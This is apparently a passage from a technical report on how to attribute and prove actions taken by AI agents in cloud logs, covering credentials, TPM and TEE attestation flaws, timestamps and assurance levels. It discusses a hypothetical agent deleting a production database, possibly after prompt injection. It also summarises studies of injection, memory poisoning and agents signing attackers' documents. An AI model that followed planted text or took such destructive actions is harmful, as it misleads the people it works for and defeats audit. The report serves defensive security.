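The Secure Enclave key authenticates the program to the identity provider, but it doesn't sign the AWS requests. Those use ordinary temporary credentials, which AWS issues after the authentication. Someone who copied the credentials from memory could use them until they expired, and the log would record their requests under the same names. Steele makes theft from the disk harder by encrypting saved credentials with another Secure Enclave key. He ties the encryption to the result of the agent check, so the program can't reuse an engineer's saved credentials for a request it identifies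 as an agent's.

An AI wrote all of the code, and Steele says he hasn't reviewed it closely. His post shows that the parts fit together, but a company shouldn't deploy the code as it stands.

The company may soon need less custom code for agents that run in AWS's cloud. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that AWS is previewing a separate SPIFFE identity for each agent or other running program. The certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can reduce this to one hour. The company should still log a session identifier, because one certificate may cover many tasks.

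### Clocks, retries and expired logs

The `deploy-bot` investigation compared times from several machines. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains that an entry's time comes from the computer that handled the request, and marks when the request was completed. B's revocation has a time from the authorisation server's clock. If the two clocks could be wrong by up to $e_1$ and $e_2$, the investigator can be sure that the first event came before the second only when

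$$t_2 - t_1 > e_1 + e_2$$

B withdrew permission more than nine minutes before the deletion, so small clock errors don't affect which came first. If B had withdrawn it at 02:14:06, one second before the deletion, and each clock could be off by a second, the times wouldn't be enough to establish the order. The deletion request might also have arrived several seconds before the deletion finished.

Some records establish the order of events without relying on clocks. A request that contains a token must be later than the token, and an entry that contains another entry's digest must be later than that entry. When events are close together in time, this is much better evidence of their order than a timestamp.

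Automatic retries can also make a log misleading. Suppose the database deletes `orders` at 02:14:07 but its reply gets lost. A's harness sends the request again at 02:14:12 and receives a "not found" error. The log now has two entries for one decision, and anyone who reads only the second might conclude that the deletion failed.

CloudTrail gives every event its own `eventID`, and the service usually adds a `requestID`. Two copies of one log entry should have the same `eventID`, but a retry is a new request and normally gets new identifiers, so the investigator has to compare the keys, parameters and times to recognise it. This is easier if the harness puts one operation identifier in every attempt and signs it. One tool call in the transcript followed by two requests suggests that the harness retried, whereas two tool calls mean that the repetition came from the model. The difference could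 matter if B had approved only one deletion.

The records on a path also tend to expire at different times. CloudTrail's built-in event history covers only 90 days, so a company that wants older entries must store them itself. If it keeps database logs for a year but the central server's records for 30 days, an investigator may be able to trace a signed request from two months ago to A's certificate but not to `build-12`. The company should set one retention period for the whole path, based on how late a dispute could start.

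CloudTrail sometimes delivers log entries late or corrects them afterwards, and an `addendum` field records the reason, such as a delivery delay or a service outage. An investigator who exports the log on the first morning should therefore repeat the search a few days later. CloudTrail also omits a request's parameters if they exceed 100 KB (some configurations allow more), and the details may then exist only in the service's own log.

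### Paths into another company's systems

If both companies use AWS, each may hold half of the evidence. AWS gives the example of Bob, who uses an encryption key from Alice's account. CloudTrail sends one entry to each account, and both entries contain the same `sharedEventID`. If the two companies are willing to compare logs, they can use this ID to confirm that their entries record the same action.

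A supplier may also work inside the customer's account. AWS (2025) introduced a way for customers to give suppliers temporary access for jobs such as installation and maintenance. According to AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025), the log provides "complete visibility and auditability" of what suppliers do with this access. The field that identifies the supplier, `invokedByDelegate`, contains only an AWS account number. The customer can tell which supplier deleted a database, but has to ask that supplier which of its people or agents did it.

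In the other direction, A might call a service that another company runs. AWS can issue a short-lived signed token containing A's AWS identity, and the outside service can check the signature. If that identity is the `deploy-bot` role, the outside company will have the same fifteen candidates.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft standard, would give the outside company a more specific name for the agent. The platform that hosts an agent would sign a statement identifying that one agent. Nobody may reassign the identifier, so an old log entry can't later appear to refer to a different agent. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not those acting for a user, so another mechanism would have to link the action to B.

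The two companies should agree in advance to pass a shared trace identifier with each request and to keep their records for the same period. After an incident, a company contacting the other should first ask it to preserve its logs, because the other company's retention period may be shorter.

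## Finding where the proof fails

With a key for each session, the investigation of the `orders` deletion ended with a single suspect, agent A. That conclusion could be wrong even if every record is genuine and every signature valid. Text from someone else might have steered A, or another program on `build-12` might have used A's key. Someone might have forged the evidence that the key was in hardware. If the dispute starts years later, the signature algorithm may no longer be secure. B might also accept every technical finding but deny having wanted the database deleted.

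### The right key, steered by someone else's text

Agents read a lot of text that their owners didn't write, such as emails, web pages and support tickets. Prompt injection means planting text in this material that the model follows as if it were an instruction. If a customer's support ticket contained such text and A deleted `orders` because of it, the database would log a valid signature from A and a token naming B. Attestation would pass too, because A's model, tools and system prompt would all be the approved ones. An investigator who looked only at these records would conclude that B had asked for the deletion or that A had misunderstood B, because nothing in them would point to the customer.

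In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain tested how much identity checks help against this and other attacks. They simulated eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and a team of five agents doing university administration. They ran 14 attacks in two of these organisations, testing each attack in five wordings on five models, three times per combination, for about 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models then voted on whether each attack had failed.

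The researchers added four layers of checks, one at a time. The first layer checks that the sender signed the request with its own key. The second checks the sender's certificate, the third checks the agent's model, tools and system prompt, and the fourth applies fixed rules to each database call. This table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed, for six of the attacks and for all 14 together:

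| Attack | No checks | Signature | + certificate | + software | + rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from an unaccepted authority | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Different model swapped in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Old request sent again | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Order from another organisation to change records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
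| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Signature checks alone raised the overall figure by only six points, almost all of it from stopping the outsider with no credentials. Adding certificate checks raised the figure to 61%. Neither check affected prompt injection, because the request came from a legitimate agent with a legitimate key. That attack failed about half the time only because some models ignored the planted text. It always succeeded on two models and failed 93% of the time on another.

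The exact percentages are uncertain. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise. For three of the attacks, they ran only some configurations and inferred the other results from how the checks work. Without those three, the overall figure rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judging models were also being tested. The agents ran on small models, mostly from 2024, so 52% is a poor estimate of how often prompt injection would fail today. The simulation also had no hardware-backed keys. But better models or hardware-backed keys wouldn't change the main result, because a signature check doesn't examine why an agent made a request.

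The fixed rules helped much more with repeated requests and unauthorised changes, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as they did without any checks (92% against 91%). For agent A, a comparable rule might be that the database blocks the deletion of any table with recent orders, whoever asks. Ganesan argues that such limits need to run outside the agent, as his mandates do, because text that takes over an agent can also switch off safeguards inside it.

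An investigator needs a record of what A read, as well as what it did, to find the planted text afterwards. The simulation's log recorded the agent, model, time, tool and a hash of the tool's arguments, but nothing from the prompt. An investigator could use that log to confirm which request A made, but not to find the ticket that led to it.

Even the full transcript of the session may not be enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted false memories 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over between sessions, so it is hard to judge how well defences work against them. A company whose agents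 have long-term memory should record where each memory came from and when, and keep those records as long as the action logs. Otherwise, the last session's transcript might suggest that A decided on its own to delete the database.

Chu also points out that actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. In one of the simulated attacks, a request combined a student's financial and academic records from two offices. Every check passed, so an investigator reviewing the entries one by one would find nothing wrong. The system's log flagged any request that read private data from two offices, including a legitimate task, so someone still had to decide which flagged requests were harmful.

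### Another program with access to the key

Malicious software on `build-12` can't copy A's key out of the TPM, but it may be able to get the TPM to sign a request. The database would then record a request from A's usual machine with a valid signature from A's key, and it would look as though A's harness had sent it. Unlike injected text, which leaves a tool call in A's transcript, this attack may leave nothing there. If the database received 61 signed requests and the transcript contains 60 calls, the extra request needs an explanation. An intruder who also controls the harness could add a matching call to the transcript, so comparing the transcript with the database's records is most useful when the transcript leaves the machine promptly.

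This weakness also lets A's operator disown an action it regrets by claiming that malware used the key, and the signature won't disprove the claim. The measured event log from `build-12` may help, since it lists the programs that started on the server. If it lists only approved software, malware is a less likely explanation, though an intruder could still have taken over an approved program that was already running.

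Ganesan's authenticator is meant to refuse requests from programs it didn't launch. Since that check is weak on many operating systems, he relies on human approval as a second barrier for the riskiest actions. Malware running under the same account as A can't produce the signature from B's phone. He also suggests studying whether each agent could run in its own lightweight virtual machine with its own attestation, which would leave far fewer programs that could have requested the signature.

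### Flaws in TPMs

The company relied on two checks when it enrolled A's key. Credential activation showed that the attestation key was in the same TPM as the certified endorsement key, and the attestation key then signed a statement that A's own key was in that TPM too. In August 2026, it became public that researchers at Intel had found two flaws that could defeat these checks. Both were in the example code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for manufacturers to build on. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes them in *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026).

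An attacker needed privileged access to the TPM's command interface, which an administrator of `build-12` would have, but didn't need to open the machine. The attacker could then get a certificate for a key stored in an ordinary file, and the company would log that key as hardware-backed. An investigator would infer that all requests signed with the key came from `build-12`, although the attacker could have sent them from anywhere.

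AMD and Intel confirmed that their products were affected. By 12 August, the day after disclosure, four other suppliers had said theirs were not, and CERT/CC listed the status of the remaining 31 as unknown. Updates for AMD's processors had been available for months, according to TechSpot, but users still had to install them.

Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) explains why that takes so long. A TPM update usually needs work from both the TPM's maker and the computer's maker, and few organisations are used to such updates because they are rare. The guidance therefore recommends assuming that any TPM might be affected, and it gives extra enrolment checks that work even on a TPM without the update. Some TPMs also let an attacker restore an older version, so an updated TPM may not stay fixed.

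For one of the two flaws, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) advises companies to stop trusting endorsement keys that use RSA, an older type of public-key cryptography, and to use elliptic-curve keys instead. After updating an affected TPM, companies should revoke its attestation keys and issue new certificates. Drake's alternative to credential activation would probably have needed the same precautions, because it also depends on a secret encrypted to the endorsement key.

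A firmware update protects only later enrolments. If someone disputes a deletion from June 2026, the investigator has to find out which firmware the TPM had when the company enrolled it, so the company should save the firmware version with the enrolment evidence. An older certificate is probably still sound, since CERT/CC's note mentions no real attacks using these flaws, but it is no longer enough by itself to prove that the key wasn't copied.

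Exploiting earlier TPM flaws required varying degrees of access. In 2019, university researchers disclosed flaws in two widely used TPM products, one of them Intel's, as Fudzilla reported. TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* describes a 2023 attack on AMD's firmware TPMs, which run inside the main processor instead of on a separate chip. The researchers could extract secrets but needed hours of physical access to the computer.

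Exploiting a flaw from May 2026 also required someone to be physically present. The flaw could reveal one type of key used to agree on shared secrets, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) rates it as low severity. That month, the Trusted Computing Group drafted *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), which concerns devices placed between a TPM and the rest of the machine.

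### Forged reports from trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment's reports are only as reliable as the processor-specific signing keys behind them. In September 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called WireTap that extracted one of these keys from an Intel server processor. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they needed physical access, less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes. They could then forge reports for SGX, an older Intel environment that protects single programs.

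A month later, many of the same researchers did the same with newer hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) again spent less than $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had priced at around $170,000. They extracted keys from fully updated Intel processors and used them to sign reports for confidential virtual machines that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. A key that A generated in such a machine could be stolen in the same way.

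After an attack like this, the company's records would show that attestation had passed and that the measurements matched the approved software. A customer would wrongly infer that A's approved harness had been running and that the server's owner couldn't have interfered. The GPU evidence would also be unreliable, because Omega, the system that links a GPU's report to the processor's report, depends on the processor's report being genuine. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

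The manufacturers don't regard this as a fault they need to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that a software update couldn't solve the problem on existing processors. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a separate physical attack that could let someone run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD called that attack out of scope too, but released firmware updates anyway.

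Treating physical attacks as out of scope is reasonable if the company mainly fears outsiders, who would have to get into a guarded data centre. This exclusion is much less reassuring in a dispute with the server's owner, who can open the machine at any time. If agent A's operator runs its own hardware and a customer accuses it of lying, the attestation report doesn't settle whether the operator lied.

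One remedy is to find out where the processor is. Intel advises anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection, and notes that owners can identify which processors' certificates belong to them. Chuang and colleagues mention accepting only processors on a list of machines in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related scheme that adds an organisation's endorsement to the attestation evidence. With any of these, a customer would reject a valid report from an unknown processor, but would still have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

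Attackers don't always need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host's software and the ability to change its firmware. A cloud provider's administrators may have this power, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect virtual machines from them.

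An attacker with the root secret can forge a report containing any firmware version. This undermines the usual defence against older flaws, which is to require a recent version. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers a different flaw, lists the minimum version values that a verifier should require for each processor family. A verifier can require those values on Milan, but a forged report would contain acceptable ones.

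AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The attack does begin with that flaw, but a version number from a processor whose secret someone has extracted is still not reliable evidence. A customer who needs evidence against its own cloud provider should probably not accept reports from Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

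The proof can also fail at the manufacturers, which hold the keys at the top of the certificate chains. A thief or a dishonest employee with one of those keys could certify chips that don't exist. Ganesan lists this dependence on hardware and cloud companies among his design's limitations. The best protection is evidence that doesn't rely on the same manufacturer, such as the database's own record and a receipt from an outside log. Forged attestation can mislead people about what was running on `build-12`, but it can't alter those records.

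### When an algorithm weakens

Secure hardware stops a thief from copying a private key, but not from calculating it. An RSA public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key without access to the TPM.

In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges. The calculation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. NIST stopped approving new signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013 because it no longer considered the keys strong enough.

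Longer keys are much safer against this method. By the standard rough formula for the best publicly known approach, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and factoring a 2048-bit number takes hundreds of billions of times as much. RSA keys in current TPMs normally have at least 2048 bits.

That estimate holds only while nobody finds a better method. A better method is already known for quantum computers, but breaking a 2048-bit key with it would take a very large quantum computer. In 2024, NIST published its first standards for post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist quantum computers because they rest on different mathematical problems from RSA.

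After someone breaks a signature algorithm, old signatures still pass every check, but so would a new forgery backdated to 2026. A forger could also forge certificates this way, and so could invent the key, its certificate and the signed request together. An investigator who knew about the break would have to disregard the signature even if it was genuine when A made it, and without that knowledge would wrongly conclude that only A's key could have produced the entry.

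An independent timestamp prevents this. The company sends a digest of the signed record to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. If the timestamp is reliable and dates from before anyone could forge A's signature, the record can't be a later forgery. The timestamp is itself a signature, though, so the company has to renew it before its algorithm weakens too. Here is how that could work for the deletion record, with invented later dates:

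1. In November 2026, A signs the request with RSA, and an outside service timestamps the signed record, also with RSA.
2. In 2027, the company sends the record, A's signature and the first timestamp to a service that uses a post-quantum algorithm. That service issues a second timestamp covering all three.
3. In 2031, somebody publishes a way to break RSA.
4. In 2034, an auditor checks the second timestamp, which shows that the first one already existed in 2027. RSA was still sound then, so the auditor can trust the first timestamp, and therefore A's signature.

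If $\sigma_A$ is A's signature and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two timestamps, then

$$T_1 = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{RSA}}(H_1(\text{record}, \sigma_A),\ 2026), \qquad T_2 = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{new}}(H_2(\text{record}, \sigma_A, T_1),\ 2027)$$

$H_2$ should be a hash function that the company expects to last. If the company renewed only the timestamp and $H_1$ later failed, a forger might be able to find a different record with the same digest. Under *Evidence Record Syntax* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an IETF standard for long-term archives, the company can renew only the timestamp when just the timestamp's signature is at risk. When the hash function is at risk, the company has to hash the original records again, which is impossible if it kept only their digests.

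The company could instead sign its old records again with its own new key. That would show that the company stood by the records in 2027, but not that nobody had altered them before then. In a dispute with a customer, the second signature has to come from someone independent. Few such signatures are needed, because one timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree can cover a million records.

Renewing the records early enough is the difficult part, because whoever finds a way to break an algorithm may use it secretly before anyone publishes it. An organisation that waits for news of a break may renew its records after forgeries have become possible. The cautious course is to add a post-quantum timestamp to every record that might matter in a later dispute.

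Adding a post-quantum timestamp doesn't require a new TPM. The Trusted Computing Group added post-quantum algorithms to its specification in March 2026, but the chips already in servers will remain in use for years. A record that A signs with an ordinary key today can have a post-quantum timestamp within minutes. A's key will still need replacing eventually, because timestamps protect old signatures but can't stop anyone from forging new ones. The elliptic-curve keys that the group recommends after the August flaws are only a temporary replacement, since a large enough quantum computer would break both them and RSA.

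### A signature is not an intention

In *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000), Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier objected to the idea that a digital signature could prevent someone from denying an action. They pointed out that a signature shows only that a computer used a private key. The key's owner may have been away from the keyboard, and a virus may have requested the signature. They criticised laws in Utah and Washington that could hold people responsible for whatever their certified key signed. Credit card customers had better protection, because the merchant had to prove any telephone purchase that a customer disputed.

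In *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000), Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli made a more legal argument, that mathematics can't decide who should have to prove what in a dispute over a signature. Someone whose handwritten signature is on a contract can always say that it is a forgery, or admit signing but argue that fraud or undue influence makes the signature invalid. Engineers used "non-repudiation" to mean that the signer couldn't deny the signature, which either took away these defences or made the signer prove them.

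Both objections apply with more force to agents. Ellison and Schneier worried about software signing without its owner's knowledge, which is how an agent normally works. B may never have seen the request to delete `orders`. Even if B approved it on a phone, approval fatigue makes that signature weak evidence of what B intended. Prompt injection is much like the fraud that McCullagh and Caelli had in mind, because an outsider deceives the signer and the signature is still genuine. Unlike a deceived person, who can usually describe what happened, A can only offer more generated text as an explanation.

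The law doesn't yet fill this gap. An agent has no legal personhood, and Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. They also note that the EU AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Ordinary negligence or contract rules may still make A's owner pay, but even then a signature doesn't prove that anybody wanted the deletion.

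The best reply is that evidence doesn't have to make denial impossible. It only has to make some explanations less likely than others. In the following illustration, B denies having asked for the deletion. The probabilities before the signature are invented, and so is the one-in-a-thousand chance that a thief elsewhere could produce a valid signature with A's hardware-backed key:

| Explanation | Before the signature | Chance of a valid signature | After the signature |
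|---|---|---|---|
| B told A to delete the database | 40% | 1 | 67% |
| Injected text steered A | 10% | 1 | 17% |
| An intruder on `build-12` used A's key | 10% | 1 | 17% |
| A thief used a copied credential elsewhere | 40% | 0.001 | Under 0.1% |

The signature almost rules out the thief, which a shared API key could not do, but it doesn't help to choose between the other three explanations. With or without the signature, B's instruction is four times as likely as injected text.

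Other records can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose injected text would have left a trace in A's saved inputs nine times out of ten. If a search finds no trace, the probability that B gave the instruction rises to about 78%. That might be enough for a company to decide whose budget should cover the repairs, but it is far too low to justify dismissing B, because there is still more than a one in five chance that B is telling the truth.

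This reply explains convincingly what signatures are worth, but it assumes that somebody will weigh the explanations. If a contract treats every request signed with A's key as the customer's own act, nobody will weigh them, and the customer is in much the same position as the key owners in Utah. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases faced a similar presumption without access to the records that might have overturned it. A company that uses signed logs to hold people responsible should therefore let those people examine the underlying evidence, including A's inputs and the attestation records, and should keep the burden of proof on the accuser.

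## Choosing how much hardware assurance to require

Secure hardware narrows down who could have used a key, but someone has to enrol each chip, update its firmware and check its attestation reports. That work is hard to justify for an agent that is only reading test data. A company therefore needs a rule for which actions require hardware-backed keys, and an easier way to identify the agents that take other actions.

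### Four assurance levels

Ganesan proposes writing such rules in terms of four assurance levels (AL), numbered 0 to 3. A service that receives a request from A's authenticator sees one of these levels, so it doesn't have to interpret evidence from every chip maker. The last column below is not part of his definitions and does not account for attacks on the hardware itself.

| Level | Where the key is | Example | What an intruder could still do |
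|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | A key file on A's disk | Copy the key and use it anywhere |
| AL1 | In an operating system's keystore without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | A short-lived cloud credential | Take over the machine, then copy the key or credential |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware | A TPM or Secure Enclave | Use the key, but only through that machine |
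| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates and measures A's code | A confidential virtual machine | Steer A with planted text |

Ganesan expects developers' laptops to reach AL2 and agents in confidential virtual machines to reach AL3. Some services accept only old-style tokens. The authenticator can get such a token for A without showing it to the model, but then records the action at AL1 or below.

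AL2 protects the key, and AL3 also protects the code that uses it. A higher level is not always better evidence, because an operator who can open the server may be able to forge an AL3 report. A customer might reasonably put more trust in an AL2 key on a machine run by someone other than that operator. A policy should specify who runs the hardware and who checks the evidence, as well as the level.

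### Matching levels to actions

Ganesan's one sample rule is that publishing requires AL2 and human approval. The other rows here are suggestions along the same lines:

| Action | Level | Other conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test data | AL1 | None | Mistakes do little harm, and the log only needs to separate A from other agents |
| Changing production | AL2 | Human approval for deletions | A stolen credential shouldn't work from another machine, and an investigator will want to know which machine acted |
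| Publishing a package | AL2 | Human approval for every release | Other people's computers may install the release automatically, so one bad release can spread widely |
| Moving money | AL2, or AL3 for large sums | Human approval of the amount and recipient; an outside verifier for large sums | Payments are hard to reverse, and the recipient or customer may dispute the operator's account |

Only invented data should count as test data. If the test database is a copy of real customer records, reading it should require the same protection as reading the production database.

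Most of the table's conditions concern approval because a better-protected key doesn't stop A from signing the wrong thing. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested this with three models that read documents containing planted instructions. When the private key was in an ordinary file, the models revealed it in 22% of 36 trials. Moving the key behind a hardware interface left the models no key file to read. But in another 72 trials with the key behind that interface, the models signed the attacker's document instead of the right one 22% of the time.

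The researchers then had the operator register a hash of the correct document before the agent read anything. The signing software rejected any other document, and the attack failed in all 72 trials. They suggest the same approach for payments, where the operator would commit to an amount and recipient before the agent opens the invoice. If nobody can know the content in advance, a person has to approve it. A second AI model was a poor substitute, because it approved a wrong file with a plausible name in all 60 trials.

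The researchers told the models to follow every instruction, so these percentages don't estimate everyday risk. They also ran the attacks against a software imitation of the hardware, but their main finding doesn't depend on using a real chip, because a chip signs whatever an authorised session sends it.

### What a signature costs

Published timings cover different things. The benchmark *p256-ecdsa-sign/aws-lc-rs* times only the calculation in one software library. *Microbenchmarking Cloud Cryptographic Workloads for Privacy-Preserving Healthcare IoT* (Webb, Niure Kandel and colleagues, 2026) timed small cloud programs that called Amazon's key service, so its figures include the trip to the service. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) gives a typical time for a separate TPM chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) timed command-line tools from start to finish, which makes the TPM look somewhat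 slower than it is.

| Where the key is | Operation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Elliptic-curve signature | 0.012 ms | *p256-ecdsa-sign/aws-lc-rs* |
| Amazon's key service | Elliptic-curve signature | 8 to 13 ms | Webb and colleagues |
| TPM | Signature | 196 ms | *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* |
| TPM | RSA signature | 341 ms | Sambrook and Sovio |
| TPM | Quote | about 550 ms | *Proof of Cloud* |

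Even at the fastest reported speed, a TPM signs thousands of times more slowly than software. The delay hardly matters for one signature, since a model may take several seconds to generate its next action.

AL3 also slows the work itself, by an amount that depends on the workload. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found that AMD's technology slowed a small database by less than 3%. The test kept all the data in memory, so a database that uses disks and networks heavily might slow more. On a GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found noticeably slower responses and a steady loss of throughput for two language models. It advises operators to measure their own model instead of assuming a fixed overhead. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that researchers haven't yet properly characterised Intel's newer link to confidential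 GPUs when many customers' agents share the hardware.

Attestation itself is fairly quick. *Proof of Cloud* measured about 0.05 seconds for an Intel report on Google's cloud and 1.1 seconds on a server the researchers set up themselves. Either delay adds little to a session if the agent gets only one report.

### An agent that makes 1,000 calls an hour

Suppose A makes 1,000 calls an hour. The TPM could sign every call, or it could sign one certificate an hour for a session key that A keeps in memory. With the 341 ms figure, the signing times are

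$$1{,}000 \times 0.341 = 341 \text{ seconds}, \qquad 0.341 + 1{,}000 \times 0.000012 \approx 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

The session key reduces signing time by a factor of almost a thousand. A cloud key service would fall in between, at roughly 8 to 13 seconds. Capacity wouldn't be a problem, because AWS's *Request quotas* lists a limit of 1,000 RSA operations a second per customer.

One agent can easily spare 341 seconds an hour, but a TPM serves the whole machine, and ten such agents would keep it busy for 57 minutes of every hour. When Sambrook and Sovio had 20 agents share one TPM, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, nearly all because the agents' session permissions expired while they waited for the chip.

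With the session key, an investigator may not be able to tell which machine signed a particular call. Suppose the TPM certifies a key at 02:00 for one hour, and a thief copies it from memory at 02:10. Any request signed in the remaining 50 minutes could have come from A or from the thief's own computer. At a steady rate, A makes about 830 calls in that time, and the investigator would have to doubt all of them. If the TPM had signed every call, the thief would have needed access to `build-12` each time, so the investigator could rule out other machines, though not other programs on `build-12`.

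If certificates expired after ten minutes, a copied key would be usable for at most that long, although a thief with continued access to the machine could copy the next key too. Certificates this short-lived would use about two seconds of TPM time an hour.

Browsers have made a similar trade-off. Websites usually keep people logged in with a cookie, a bearer secret that the browser sends with each request. TPMs are too slow to sign every request, according to a presentation at W3C, the web standards body. With Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser therefore creates one key per session, in secure hardware where possible, and uses it to obtain short-lived cookies.

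Google made Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) generally available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figure. According to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome falls back to a long-lived cookie if the TPM is busy and the website still issues one. An agent system with a similar fallback should log which credential it used, or an investigator may wrongly treat a copyable secret as hardware-backed.

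For A, a sensible compromise is to sign every call with the session key and add a TPM signature to dangerous ones. If five of the 1,000 calls change production, the extra signatures take 1.7 seconds. The database must reject any deletion without a TPM signature, because otherwise a thief could send the request with the session key alone. Microsoft (2025) describes a related technique, Device-Bound Request Signing, which ties a request to the device that sent it.

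### The case for ordinary workload identity

Many companies could clear up most of their ambiguous log entries without using a TPM at all. Go back to the fifteen users of `deploy-bot`. With nothing but the shared role to go on, the chance that A deleted the database was about 7%. Now suppose that each user has a separate short-lived credential and the log shows A's. If any of the other fourteen had deleted the database, assume a 1% chance that they would have done it with A's credential. The probability that A was responsible is then

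$$\frac{1}{1 + 14 \times 0.01} \approx 0.88$$

Moving A's key into a TPM might lower that 1% to 0.1%, which would raise the answer to about 99%. This is a gain of 11 percentage points, compared with 81 from separate credentials.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If A's credential is easy enough to steal that the chance is 10%, separate credentials give only 42%, and the TPM becomes the larger improvement. The TPM also helps little if the other users can run programs on `build-12`. A company should therefore first find out who can read A's credentials, which usually costs less than buying new hardware.

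Software can also record permission better than a TPM does. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker program that holds the power to change production systems so that agents don't need it. When an agent presents a signed approval for one change, the broker obtains a credential limited to that change and records the decision and the outcome. The credential lasts 60 seconds in Kubernetes and 15 minutes in AWS, the shortest AWS allows.

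Using a broker works only if production systems reject changes from any other source. The broker's administrators could also abuse it, but a company that only needs to settle internal questions may accept that risk.

Ordinary workload identity seems to be the right starting point for most internal agents. It costs less to run, it works in any cloud, and it gives the company the separate names it would need anyway to use hardware-backed keys.

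### When hardware is worth the cost

The clearest reason to require hardware-backed keys is to prevent attackers from copying them. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with one stolen credential, but malware that stays on a laptop can keep sending new ones to the attacker. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) points out that a key held in hardware forces such malware to act from the victim's device, where defenders are more likely to notice it.

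In the other case, the customer doesn't trust the operator. With ordinary workload identity, the operator can issue A's name to any program, and software the operator controls can't rule this out. Attestation can rule it out if someone independent checks it and the operator can't tamper with the machine.

*Proof of Cloud* proposes meeting the second condition by matching a confidential virtual machine's report with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. A match is evidence that the machine is in the provider's data centre and out of the operator's physical reach. The check takes about 0.6 seconds. The customer still has to trust the cloud provider to guard the data centre.

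Customers who distrust an operator don't always need hardware. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives A's request signs a receipt for it and sends the receipt to a transparency log. The operator can't forge that signature or remove the entry unnoticed. The receipt may settle a dispute about whether A sent a request, but the service can't see what software was running on the operator's machine, so only attestation offers evidence of that.

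### What companies do now

Many companies have not yet given their agents separate names. Ganesan's figures for static keys (53%) and OAuth (8.5%) on MCP servers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer's team at Astrix collected the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 code repositories and used a language model to classify them. The team also found that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables.

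The study is less precise than its size suggests. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages probably describe about 3,700 servers. The language model put 26.4% in an "unknown" category, so OAuth's true share could be much higher. README files show how developers tell people to configure a server, which may differ from what companies do. Astrix sells short-lived credentials for agents and released a free tool for the problem along with the study.

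Leaked keys are more direct evidence. According to Ganesan, the security company GitGuardian found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, but its count is based on real files rather than opinions.

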